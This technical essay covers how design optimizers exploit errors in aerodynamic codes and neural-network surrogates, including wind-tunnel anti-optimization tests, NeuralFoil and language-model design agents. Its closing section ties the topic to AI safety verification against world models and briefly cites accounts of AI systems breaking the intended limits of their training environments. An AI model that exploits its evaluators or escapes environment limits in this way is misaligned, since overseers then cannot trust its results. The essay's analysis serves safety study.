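Rasines and Verstraete, in *On the Challenges of Surrogate-Based Aerodynamic Shape Optimisation*, provide measurements of a shared error. Before an optimization, they compared MSES and SU2 with wind tunnel data for a supercritical airfoil, the SC(2)-0710, at a lift coefficient of 0.7 and a Reynolds number of 40 million. They ran SU2 as a RANS code with a transition model. The drag-divergence Mach number, which is the start of the steep drag rise as Mason defines it, came out as follows:

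| Source | Drag-divergence Mach number |
|---|---|
| MSES | 0.764 |
| SU2 | 0.766 |
| Wind tunnel | 0.780 |

The codes differ by 0.002, but both are at least 0.014 below the measurement. In the tunnel, drag dipped briefly around Mach 0.77 before rising steeply, and neither code reproduced the dip. The tunnel data may also contain errors, but someone with only the two computations would have had no reason to doubt them.

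Rasines and Verstraete considered the agreement good enough for optimization. It may be good enough for ranking similar airfoils if the codes understate the drag-divergence Mach number of every candidate by about the same amount, but the missing dip makes this less certain. One objective of the optimization was to raise the drag-divergence Mach number, and an optimizer using these codes could remove a feature that causes such a dip without any loss in computed performance. Recomputing the result with the other code would not reveal the mistake.

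## Searching for a code's errors on purpose: the Mars airplane wing test

An experiment can reveal an error that two codes share, but wind tunnel time is limited, so engineers have to choose which cases to test. They could use an optimizer to choose, because optimizers tend to find the cases that a code handles badly. Cruz develops this idea in a 2003 Virginia Tech doctoral thesis, *An Application of Anti-Optimization in the Process of Validating Aerodynamic Codes*, starting from an earlier wing design by Unger.

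### A constraint against swept wing tips

Unger's thesis, *Integrated aerodynamic-structural wing design optimization*, includes the design of a Mach 3 airliner with a range of 6,500 miles. The optimizer minimized take-off weight using 21 design variables, 11 of which set the wing's outline. A panel method based on linear supersonic theory gave the drag due to lift, and a formula fitted partly to existing aircraft gave the wing's weight.

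In some early runs the wing ended in a narrow, highly swept "spike", which slightly reduced the computed drag. Unger considered the shape unrealistic and required the wing to be at least 3 feet wide, measured at right angles to its leading edge.

The constraint excludes the spike but does not change the computed drag of any shape that remains. If the code overstates the benefit of a swept tip, it still does so for a tip slightly wider than 3 feet. Neither of Unger's two finished wings reached the limit, but the outer parts of their leading edges were swept 60 and 62 degrees, up from 53 at the start. There is no way to tell from the constraint how much of the added sweep was a real improvement.

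It also leaves the cause of the spike unknown. The drag codes may have been wrong, or the weight formula may have underestimated the weight of a kind of tip that existing aircraft do not have. A constraint is a reasonable remedy if the shape would be unacceptable anyway, for example because nobody could build it. Otherwise the designer has to keep noticing strange shapes and forbidding them, and will miss an error that produces an ordinary-looking wing.

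Improving the model takes more work, but it can also correct the results for shapes that nobody thought to forbid. *Implementing Aerodynamic Predictions from Computational Fluid Dynamics in Multidisciplinary Design Optimization* (Knill, 1997) took this approach for a similar supersonic airliner.

### The idea of anti-optimization

Haftka and Kao proposed using an optimizer to find errors on purpose. They were studying competing theories of when composite laminates break, and suggested searching for the cases where the theories disagreed most, then testing them. Other researchers later did the search and the experiments, which supported one of the two theories they compared.

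Cruz traces similar ideas to chemistry. Hunter and Reiner proposed a procedure for choosing between two models of a chemical reaction. The experimenter fits both models to a first set of measurements, then takes the next measurement where their predictions differ most. Box and Hill extended the approach to more than two models and accounted for the uncertainty in the predicted differences.

The name "anti-optimization" comes from structural engineering, where Isaac Elishakoff used it for a search for the least favourable response. In Elishakoff, Haftka and Fang (1994), in *Structural design under bounded uncertainty*, the loads on a structure are uncertain but have known limits. The design problem then has two levels. In outline, the designer has to

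minimize W(x) subject to max g(x, p) ≤ 0, over all p in P,

where W is the weight of design x, P is the set of possible loads p, and g is positive if the structure fails. The outer search improves the structure while the inner one looks for the loads most likely to break it.

If the structure responds linearly to its loads, the inner search needs to check only the corners of P. The largest loads do not always produce the largest stress, as Elishakoff and his co-authors demonstrated on a ten-bar truss. Suppose the stress in a bar is 2p₁ − p₂, and each load can be anywhere between 50 and 100. The stress is 100 when both loads are 100, but it rises to 150 when p₁ = 100 and p₂ = 50.

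Cruz used the term for a search for the largest difference between a computation and an experiment:

maximize |C_measured − C_computed|.

An ordinary optimizer that minimizes drag tends to find, by accident, errors that make drag look too low, and only on shapes that already perform well in the code. Anti-optimization deliberately looks for errors in both directions.

Cruz also argues that large errors are easier to diagnose than small ones. Inadequate physics, poor convergence or a programming mistake can each cause a small discrepancy, so its size does little to identify the cause. His computed maximum lift coefficient varied by up to 0.016 when he refined the grid. A discrepancy of 0.01 could therefore be numerical noise, but one of 0.1 almost certainly has another cause.

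### Predicting the maximum lift of a Mars airplane

Cruz chose a problem that nobody had tested the codes on. In one proposed mission, an airplane arrives at Mars folded inside a protective shell, unfolds in the air after its release and has to pull out of a steep dive. The Martian atmosphere is so thin that the airplane loses several kilometres of altitude while pulling out. The higher the wing's maximum lift coefficient, the less altitude it loses.

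During the dive, the airplane can reach Mach 0.8, which is typical of airliners, at a Reynolds number as low as 43,000, which is typical of birds and model aircraft. MSES, the code Drela had used for the Daedalus airfoil, computed the lift of the airfoil section at each angle of attack. A lifting line code then used these results to compute the lift of the whole wing, which it represented as 300 vortices along a line a quarter of the chord behind the leading edge.

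The lifting line code finds the strength of the vortices by requiring the air to follow the wing at a point behind each one. The distance from the vortex to that point is

h = (c/2) × (a/2π),

where c is the chord and a is the slope of the airfoil's lift curve, with the angle in radians. In thin-airfoil theory a is 2π, so h is half the chord. Near maximum lift the slope computed by MSES falls, the point moves closer to the vortex, and a weaker vortex is enough to turn the air. An error in the airfoil data therefore carries over to the wing.

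The wind tunnel model was a plain rectangular wing with a span of 43 centimetres and a chord of just under 9 centimetres. Cruz tested it in Langley's Transonic Dynamics Tunnel, which can run at near-vacuum pressures. The planned tests covered Mach 0.3 to 0.8 and Reynolds numbers from 25,000 to 250,000, although the force balance's limits ruled out some combinations.

### Two phases of wind tunnel runs

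For the first phase, Cruz planned 18 runs at 11 combinations of Mach and Reynolds number. He needed to cover the whole range well, with extra runs where the measurements would be least accurate. The estimated random error in lift was about 0.2 newtons at every condition. That is about 0.1 percent of the 140 newtons of lift expected at the highest air loads, but about 1 percent of the 20 newtons expected at the lowest.

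One planning method minimized the largest random error but placed most of the runs along the edge with the lowest air loads, leaving large gaps elsewhere. Another spread the runs more evenly. Cruz combined the two and made three or four runs at each of three conditions on the low-load edge.

At 10 of the 11 planned conditions, the computed and measured maximum lift coefficients were within 0.05 of each other, which Cruz considered accurate enough for preliminary design. The exception was Mach 0.50 at a Reynolds number of about 37,000. In the second phase, he tested five new conditions around this one to confirm the disagreement and see how far it extended. He also added a condition at Mach 0.8, near the lowest Reynolds number.

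The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the uncertainty of the difference at the 95 percent confidence level. Cruz's summary table swaps the measured and computed columns, so the values here come from his separate lists.

| Mach number | Reynolds number | Phase | Measured maximum lift coefficient | Computed | Measured minus computed | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
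| 0.301 | 249,123 | First | 1.023 | 1.036 | −0.013 | ±0.024 |
| 0.300 | 59,140 | First | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.001 | ±0.044 |
| 0.451 | 138,206 | First | 0.991 | 0.978 | 0.013 | ±0.024 |
| 0.450 | 92,088 | Second | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.020 | ±0.027 |
| 0.452 | 40,055 | Second | 0.985 | 0.900 | 0.085 | ±0.043 |
| 0.501 | 69,870 | Second | 0.986 | 0.935 | 0.051 | ±0.028 |
| 0.500 | 36,790 | First | 0.987 | 0.881 | 0.106 | ±0.042 |
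| 0.550 | 90,900 | Second | 0.998 | 0.944 | 0.054 | ±0.025 |
| 0.551 | 33,521 | Second | 0.978 | 0.860 | 0.118 | ±0.041 |
| 0.700 | 27,680 | First | 0.850 | 0.810 | 0.040 | ±0.035 |

The largest reliable disagreement was at Mach 0.551 and a Reynolds number of 33,521, where the computed value was 0.118 too low, or 0.077 too low at the lower end of the uncertainty range. Cruz estimated by interpolation that the difference exceeds 0.05 between about Mach 0.39 and 0.61 at the lowest Reynolds numbers tested, and at Reynolds numbers up to about 95,000. The outer parts of this region are less certain. The whole uncertainty range lies above 0.05 only at Mach 0.500 and 0.551, on the low-load edge.

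The largest error was at a mid-range Mach number, and only one of the 11 planned conditions had indicated it. Before the test, Cruz had informally asked aerodynamicists where they expected the worst agreement between the code and the test. All of them named the highest Mach number and lowest Reynolds number, a corner of the test range. Checking the corners would have been enough for a linear structure.

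### How reliable the disagreement is

Choosing the largest of many measured differences favours conditions where measurement error happens to enlarge the difference, much like the optimizer's curse. Repeated runs reduce this risk. Four runs at Mach 0.500 gave maximum lift coefficients between 0.985 and 0.992, so random error cannot explain a difference of 0.106. Cruz made only one run at Mach 0.551, but the neighbouring results support its result.

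Repeated runs do not reduce systematic errors, such as a faulty calibration. At Mach 0.551 the systematic uncertainty in the measurement was 0.035, five times the random uncertainty of 0.007. Adding an estimated 0.020 for the computation gives

√(0.035² + 0.007² + 0.020²) = 0.041.

Cruz concluded that he should have done more to reduce the systematic part, for example by recalibrating the force balance for smaller loads.

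The search also turned up a false disagreement. At Mach 0.8 and a Reynolds number of 24,584, the measured and computed maximum lift coefficients differed by 0.113, almost as much as at Mach 0.551. But lift kept rising with the angle of attack, so there was no maximum. Cruz had decided beforehand to use the point where the lift curve has zero curvature, and a small change in the curve can move this point a long way. Between 10 and 20 degrees, the measured and computed curves never differed by more than 0.046. A search for disagreement can therefore exploit a badly defined quantity, as drag minimization can exploit a badly chosen objective.

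### The missing diagnosis

Cruz did not try to find the cause of the error. His test shows that a deliberate search can find a large discrepancy, but it does not show whether large discrepancies are easier to explain.

At Mach 0.3, reducing the Reynolds number from 249,000 to 59,000 lowered the maximum lift coefficient by 0.064 in the wind tunnel and 0.078 in the MSES computation. At about Mach 0.45, reducing it from 138,000 to 40,000 again lowered the computed value by 0.078, but lowered the measured value by only 0.006. MSES seems to have overpredicted the effect of a low Reynolds number at the higher Mach number, which suggests a problem in how it computes the boundary layer.

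An incorrect critical N is an unlikely explanation. Cruz had estimated N from turbulence measurements in the tunnel, and at Mach 0.6 and a Reynolds number of 31,410, varying it within its uncertainty changed the maximum lift coefficient by less than 0.01. The calculation of wave growth or of the separation bubble could still be wrong. The experiment could also be at fault. The computation left out the block that joined the wing to the force balance, and Cruz wanted a closer check of the model's shape. The pressures he measured at 28 points on the wing might help to separate these explanations, but he left their analysis to later work.

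Because the computed lift was too low, exploiting this error would not have helped an optimizer maximize lift. The optimizer might instead have rejected a good wing. The error is safe for the Mars airplane, since the real airplane would lose less altitude than predicted.

### From two flight conditions to many shape variables

Cruz varied only the Mach and Reynolds numbers, on one wing. His second phase amounted to a single search step, with new conditions chosen by judgement. He admitted that an educated guess could have planned the first phase equally well, but expected guessing to be much harder with three or more variables. The largest error was also at the edge of the test range, so there may be a larger one at Reynolds numbers where the balance could not measure accurately.

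An airfoil optimizer searches a far larger space. Trying five values of each of two variables takes 25 tests. Doing the same with 20 shape variables would take 5²⁰ tests, or about 95 trillion, and each new shape would need its own wind tunnel model. Even an efficient search could test only a tiny fraction of these shapes.

Engineers could instead follow Haftka and Kao's original suggestion and compare two codes. The optimizer would look for the shape x that maximizes |D₁(x) − D₂(x)|, where D₁ and D₂ are the drag values from the two codes. The engineers would build only that shape. They would have to restrict the search to plausible airfoils, because otherwise it would probably end at an impractical shape with massive separation. The method would also miss errors that the two codes share, such as the low drag-divergence Mach numbers that Rasines and Verstraete obtained from both MSES and SU2.

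Firmin and McDonald came closer to testing codes with a deliberately difficult shape. They designed a wing whose boundary layer would flow strongly sideways in places and be about to separate near the trailing edge. The wing was unusually thick, with unusual camber and twist, and tests of a pilot model indicated that it produced the intended flow. But they chose the difficulties from their knowledge of aerodynamics, so the wing could expose only the kinds of weakness they already suspected. An automatic search over many shape variables is more practical when a computer can evaluate both models quickly, as in the search for adversarial inputs that make a neural network fail.

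## Neural networks in place of the analysis code

When a neural network replaces the analysis code, even ordinary drag minimization resembles a search for inputs on which the network fails. Engineers train this surrogate on airfoils that the code has analysed, which makes its errors small for similar shapes. The optimizer searches for a shape better than any in the training set, so it tends to move towards shapes on which nobody has checked the network.

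### How a search leaves the training shapes

Suppose a single design variable x describes an airfoil, and the analysis code gives a drag of

D(x) = 100 − 20x + 10x² counts.

The lowest drag is 90 counts, at x = 1. An engineer runs the code only for airfoils between x = 0 and x = 0.5 and trains a network on the results. Many common networks turn into straight lines far from their training data. If this one continues beyond x = 0.5 with the slope it has there, it predicts

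92.5 − 10(x − 0.5).

This line has no minimum, so a gradient search follows it to whatever limit the engineer has set for x. At x = 3 the network predicts 67.5 counts, but the code gives 130, which is 30 more than at x = 0. The best airfoil, at x = 1, is also outside the training range, and the network's prediction there is only 2.5 counts too low. But the slope is the same all along the line, so it can't be used to decide where to stop.

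A Bayesian search has more to go on, because its model supplies a standard deviation σ along with each predicted drag μ. For problems without constraints, Plaban and colleagues chose the next shape by its expected improvement. When the aim is low drag, this is

(b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (b − μ)/σ,

where b is the lowest drag that the code has computed so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Take b = 100 counts and two candidates:

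| Candidate | μ | σ | Expected improvement | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 1 | 2.0 | 100 |
| B | 101 | 10 | 3.5 | 121 |

Expected improvement is higher for B, although B's predicted drag is higher and far less certain. Choosing B makes sense if the search will run the analysis code on whichever shape it picks. If B turns out badly, the search has lost one run and the model has become more accurate in that region. If nobody plans to run the code again, uncertainty should count against a candidate, which favours A because its pessimistic drag estimate, μ + 2σ, is lower. Either way, σ comes from the same fitted model as μ and may be wrong in the same places.

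### How NeuralFoil learned from XFOIL

Peter Sharpe and John Hansman of MIT trained NeuralFoil on nearly 8 million cases. For each one, their program blended three airfoils drawn at random from a database of 2,174, changed the thickness and randomly altered the shape. It then ran XFOIL at a random angle of attack, Reynolds number and critical N. The runs took about a day on a computing cluster, and XFOIL converged in 56 percent of them.

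The network receives 18 numbers describing the shape and seven describing the flow conditions. It predicts lift, drag, pitching moment, the transition points and the state of the boundary layer at 64 positions. Sharpe and Hansman found that the drag predictions were most accurate when training also gave some weight to the other outputs.

*NeuralFoil* kept 5 percent of the cases out of the training. On these, which include many stalled airfoils, the largest of its eight networks had an average drag error of 2.0 percent relative to XFOIL. This network analysed 100,000 airfoils in 12 seconds, while XFOIL took 42 minutes. XFOIL can run faster with fewer panels, so the paper also compares the two at equal accuracy. NeuralFoil was still at least 8 times as fast for single cases and up to nearly 1,000 times as fast for large batches.

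NeuralFoil's predicted drag varies smoothly with the shape, so a gradient search does not get stuck in the small dips that Adler and colleagues found in XFOIL. NeuralFoil also always returns an answer, whereas XFOIL often fails on an extreme shape. This keeps the optimizer running but removes a crude warning that the shape is unreasonable.

### A confidence score based on convergence

To replace that warning, NeuralFoil returns a score between 0 and 1, which Sharpe and Hansman call analysis confidence. They trained it on XFOIL's failures as well as its successes, so it estimates whether XFOIL would converge. The formula is

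confidence = 1/(1 + e^(d² − ℓ)),

where ℓ is a raw output of the network and d is the Mahalanobis distance from the average training case. This distance counts standard deviations and allows for correlations between the inputs. Far from the training data, ℓ grows at most in proportion to the distance, while d² grows with its square. The confidence therefore falls to zero in every direction, which an ordinary network would not guarantee.

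A confidence of 0.90 requires ℓ to exceed d² by ln 9, or about 2.2. Because d² averages 25 over the training data, or 1 for each of the 25 inputs, the network must output an ℓ of about 27 to reach that confidence in a typical case. It can learn to do this because the formula includes the d² term during training.

In one test the score fell near stall, as it should, and also at a Reynolds number of about 80,000, where a small change in conditions determined whether a separated layer reattached. Sharpe and Hansman suggest using the score as a constraint to keep the optimizer where the network is reliable.

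However, NeuralFoil's confidence score does not measure how far its drag is from XFOIL's, or how far XFOIL's drag is from a real airfoil's. If XFOIL converges easily to a wrong value for an airfoil, the confidence score will probably be high.

### The Daedalus problem in seven seconds

*NeuralFoil* describes design optimization as an adversarial process in which the optimizer exploits the model's errors as well as the physics. Sharpe and Hansman therefore tested their network on Drela's six-point Daedalus problem, for which an expert had already designed an airfoil, the DAE-11. Starting from the NACA 0012, the optimization took about seven seconds on a laptop and produced an airfoil close to the DAE-11. This airfoil also performed well in XFOIL, so they concluded that NeuralFoil is not prone to this kind of exploitation.

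The airfoil optimized with NeuralFoil and one optimized with XFOIL both had a slight hollow in the lower surface, which did not suit the aircraft's film covering. Since the hollow appeared with both codes, it came from the problem statement and not from the network.

Fazliani and colleagues repeated the problem and required a confidence above 0.90 at all six lift coefficients. NeuralFoil predicted drag within 0.5 percent of XFOIL's for the best airfoils from four of their five optimizers. The largest error among all five was 2.67 percent.

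These results are good, but the problem suits the network. Requiring low drag at six lift coefficients, a minimum thickness at two spars and a limit on the pitching moment leads to a fairly ordinary airfoil, and NeuralFoil was trained on variations on ordinary airfoils.

### A single operating point and a larger error

Fazliani and colleagues found the error of about 9 percent in the lift-to-drag ratio in a search at one condition, an angle of attack of 5 degrees and a Reynolds number of 10 million. Without constraints, the optimizers reached predicted ratios of 400 to 700 on aerodynamically meaningless shapes. Making an airfoil thinner and more curved raised the predicted ratio but lowered NeuralFoil's confidence, so the search moved toward shapes for which its predictions were least reliable.

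With constraints on confidence, thickness, pitching moment and waviness, the best lift-to-drag ratios from four different optimizers ranged from 255 to 364. A gradient search then refined all four results to practically the same airfoil, with a predicted ratio of about 360. XFOIL gave 327 for this airfoil, so if the predicted lift was correct, the drag was 10 percent higher than predicted.

The confidence limit excluded the absurd shapes but left a substantial error. Such a limit gives the optimizer no reason to stay well inside it, so the search tends to end near the edge, where the predictions are worst. The agreement among four optimizers doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, because they all used the same network.

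Even a tiny prediction error can make an optimized design unacceptable when the design lies on a limit. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) reports a design whose predicted pitching moment coefficient, −0.09181, just satisfied a lower limit of −0.092. A flow solution gave −0.09226, so an error of only half a percent made the design unacceptable. Of six optimizations that used the surrogate alone, four produced acceptable designs. Fazliani and colleagues similarly found that NeuralFoil's pitching moment was wrong by 0.003 to 0.005 near the limit. They tightened the limit from −0.133 to −0.125 during the refinement so that the final airfoil would satisfy the original limit in XFOIL.

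A surrogate's predictions can also remain accurate for optimized designs. In *CANTO* (2026), an optimizer minimized drag under several minimum-volume constraints, and flow solutions for the resulting designs were within 2.2 percent of the surrogate's predictions. For one design, the predicted drag coefficient was 0.1566 and the recomputed value was 0.1586. The best comparable design in the training data had a drag coefficient of 0.1867, so the improvement was 15 percent and the prediction error was just over 1 percent. An error of that size would be serious if the optimizer had reduced drag by only 2 percent.

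### Drag too low to be physical

Sometimes basic aerodynamics is enough to expose a false result. Fazliani and colleagues used a surrogate called BlendedNet to minimize the total drag of a blended-wing-body aircraft at an average lift coefficient of about 0.206. The optimizers converged on a stubby shape with an aspect ratio of 1.02 and a drag of 30 to 40 counts, compared with 270 for the reference design. The usual formula for minimum induced drag gives

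0.206²/(π × 1.02) = 0.0132,

or 132 counts. The surrogate thus predicted less than a third of the drag that lift alone would cause, before any friction.

They then required an aspect ratio of at least 2.5, and the predicted drag rose to between 60 and 70 counts. If the new shape lay at that limit, its induced drag would be at least 54 counts, leaving implausibly little for all other drag. The optimizers had moved to a different part of the design space, where other variables were at their limits. As with Unger's swept wing tips, forbidding one strange shape did not correct the model error that had led to it.

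The same thing happened with a car. Four optimizers, one of them driven by a language model, all reached a drag coefficient of about 0.065, far below that of any ordinary car. In the final shape, 13 of the 20 design variables were at their limits and the rear of the body was almost on the ground. When Fazliani and colleagues tightened the limits, even more variables ended up at them. They had no flow code for this car and could not recompute the drag, so the evidence for exploitation is strong but indirect.

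They also built a set of automatic checks for such designs. The car passed all the aerodynamic checks, including one that accepted any drag coefficient from 0 to 1.5. Three geometric checks raised warnings, including one for the number of variables near their limits. A language model given these warnings and pictures of the car rated its physical credibility as low.

### Limits, penalties and new data

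A designer can restrict the search to realistic shapes. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) does this for cars by repeatedly moving each changed shape back towards the shapes in the training data. Its surrogate had smaller errors on the resulting cars than on those from the competing methods. The surrogate still predicted 30 percent less drag for each car, but flow solutions gave an average reduction of 17.35 percent.

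The surrogate predicted only pressure drag, while the flow solutions also included friction, so part of that shortfall is not an error. If friction makes up a fifth of a car's drag and does not change, a 30 percent cut in pressure drag lowers the total by 24 percent. Like any restriction to familiar shapes, the method may also exclude a better unfamiliar one.

An uncertainty penalty allows unfamiliar shapes but makes them score worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) tests one on airfoils derived from the RAE 2822 and another transonic section. The optimization aimed for a high lift-to-drag ratio and a high lift coefficient at buffet onset, which a surrogate predicted. Without the penalty, the buffet predictions for several cases were too optimistic. The penalty reduced the prediction error by 32.8 percent on average.

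The predicted results were similar with and without the penalty, but flow solutions showed that the penalized search produced better airfoils.

The penalty works only if the estimated uncertainty is still meaningful for the shapes that an optimizer proposes. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt that it is in *WingBench*. They trained classifiers to recognize wings for which a RANS computation would fail, and rated them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.71 on data like the training data, but 0.41 to 0.75 on wings proposed by optimizers, where some did worse than guessing.

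The remaining option is to run the analysis code on the optimizer's own candidates and use the results to correct the search. Yang and colleagues measured the benefit of this on transonic wings with 38 design variables. Their surrogate model, AeroTransformer, takes about a second per wing, while the RANS code takes about 30 processor-hours and often fails to produce a grid or a converged solution. The surrogate was trained only on successful computations, so it often predicted excellent performance for wings on which the code then failed. Each optimization could run the code on 32 wings.

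The comparison covered three versions of CMA-ES, a search method that draws candidates from a normal distribution and shifts it towards the better ones. The table shows how often the code returned a valid result for a wing the method selected.

| Use of the RANS results | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; test the 32 wings that the surrogate rates highest | 0% | 26% | 37% |
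| Choose the next wing from a fixed list | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Change which new wings the search generates | 4% | 77% | 77% |

Reordering a fixed list barely helped, because the surrogate had already filled the list with wings that shared the same faults. Letting the results influence new proposals made a large difference except at low lift. At medium lift, all ten runs of that version produced a valid wing, and the average lift-to-drag ratio was 33.0. Each of the other versions produced a valid wing in only four in ten runs, though those wings had a slightly higher average ratio of about 33.2.

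Yang and colleagues fitted simpler models to the RANS results and used them to correct AeroTransformer's ratings, without retraining AeroTransformer. They caution that a failed computation does not prove that a wing is bad, since another program might have built a grid for it. The feedback therefore steered the search away from wings that this code could not handle, some of which may have been good.

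If the surrogate predicts the whole flow and not just the drag, a solver can start from that prediction and iterate until the flow equations are satisfied. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* pairs a surrogate with a Newton solver, a fast iterative method for such equations. In principle, errors in the surrogate then affect the computing time but not the answer. They could still change the answer for airfoils like those in the NACA 0012 benchmark, where the starting guess determined which of two flows the code found.

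### Language models as designers

The optimizer can also be a language model. In *TurboAgent* (2026), a language model proposes average values for a compressor's design variables, and the program tries designs scattered around them. Yang and colleagues let their language-model agents inspect the training data, write and run code, query AeroTransformer up to 4,096 times and test 32 wings with the RANS code. After 32 tests, the agents' best wings had an average ratio of 33.0 at medium lift, the same as the best version of CMA-ES, though the two methods had started with different information.

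Some agents noticed that a model was too optimistic and corrected for it. One ran CMA-ES on the surrogate, found that the RANS results were worse than predicted, and added a penalty for distance from the training data. Its best ratio then rose from 33.15 to 33.40. Another agent trained its own predictor, which became about 12 percent too optimistic, while AeroTransformer stayed within 0.5 percent.

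These agents could find such errors because they received RANS results during the search. The language-model optimizer that designed the car had only the surrogate, and it produced the same implausible shape as the conventional methods, despite any knowledge of cars encoded in the language model.

Agents that set up flow computations need a further check, because a computation can finish normally and still be wrong. *AI CFD Scientist* (2026) has a second model inspect pictures of the computed flow before the agent may use the result. In a test, the second model found 14 of 16 planted errors that the solver's own checks had missed.

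### Errors learned from the original code

None of these remedies makes a network more accurate than the code that supplied its training data. *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model* (2026) describes a surrogate that reproduced computed lift, drag and pitching moment almost perfectly at transonic speeds. But the computed shock position differed from the one measured in the wind tunnel, especially on the middle and outer wing, and the surrogate had the same error until it was corrected with measured pressures.

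NeuralFoil's results for the RAE 2822 show an inherited error of this kind. At an angle of attack of 1 degree, MSES and a newer version of XFOIL that can represent shocks both compute a slight fall in drag just before the steep drag rise. Sharpe and Hansman believe the fall is real, because accelerating air in the supersonic region delays transition. The older XFOIL does not predict it, and neither does NeuralFoil. Sharpe and Hansman trained the network on XFOIL results at Mach 0 and added the effects of higher speeds with separate formulas, which do not feed back into the boundary layer. An optimizer using NeuralFoil would therefore gain nothing from a shape that made good use of this effect.

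### Verifying AI systems against a world model

Some proposals for AI safety would also rely on a model to judge what an optimizer or other system may do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that proves the system meets it. The proof holds relative to the world model, much as an optimized airfoil satisfies its constraints according to the analysis code. Experience with airfoils suggests that a model's accuracy on ordinary cases is poor evidence of its accuracy on the actions a capable system would select, and that a second model with the same omissions adds little assurance. Similar behaviour occurs outside aerodynamics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts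 of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including some that broke the intended limits of their training environments.

The analogy is weaker in two ways that favour the proposal. A verifier only has to establish that an action is acceptable, with a margin if necessary, rather than seek the highest score. Its world model can also be deliberately pessimistic, whereas airfoil codes usually aim for the most accurate value. Other differences make verification harder. Engineers know the equations of airflow, even if they cannot solve them fully, but nobody has comparable equations for the effects of an AI system on people and institutions. Engineers can also test an airfoil in a wind tunnel before anyone flies with it, while some actions of an AI system cannot be tested safely beforehand.
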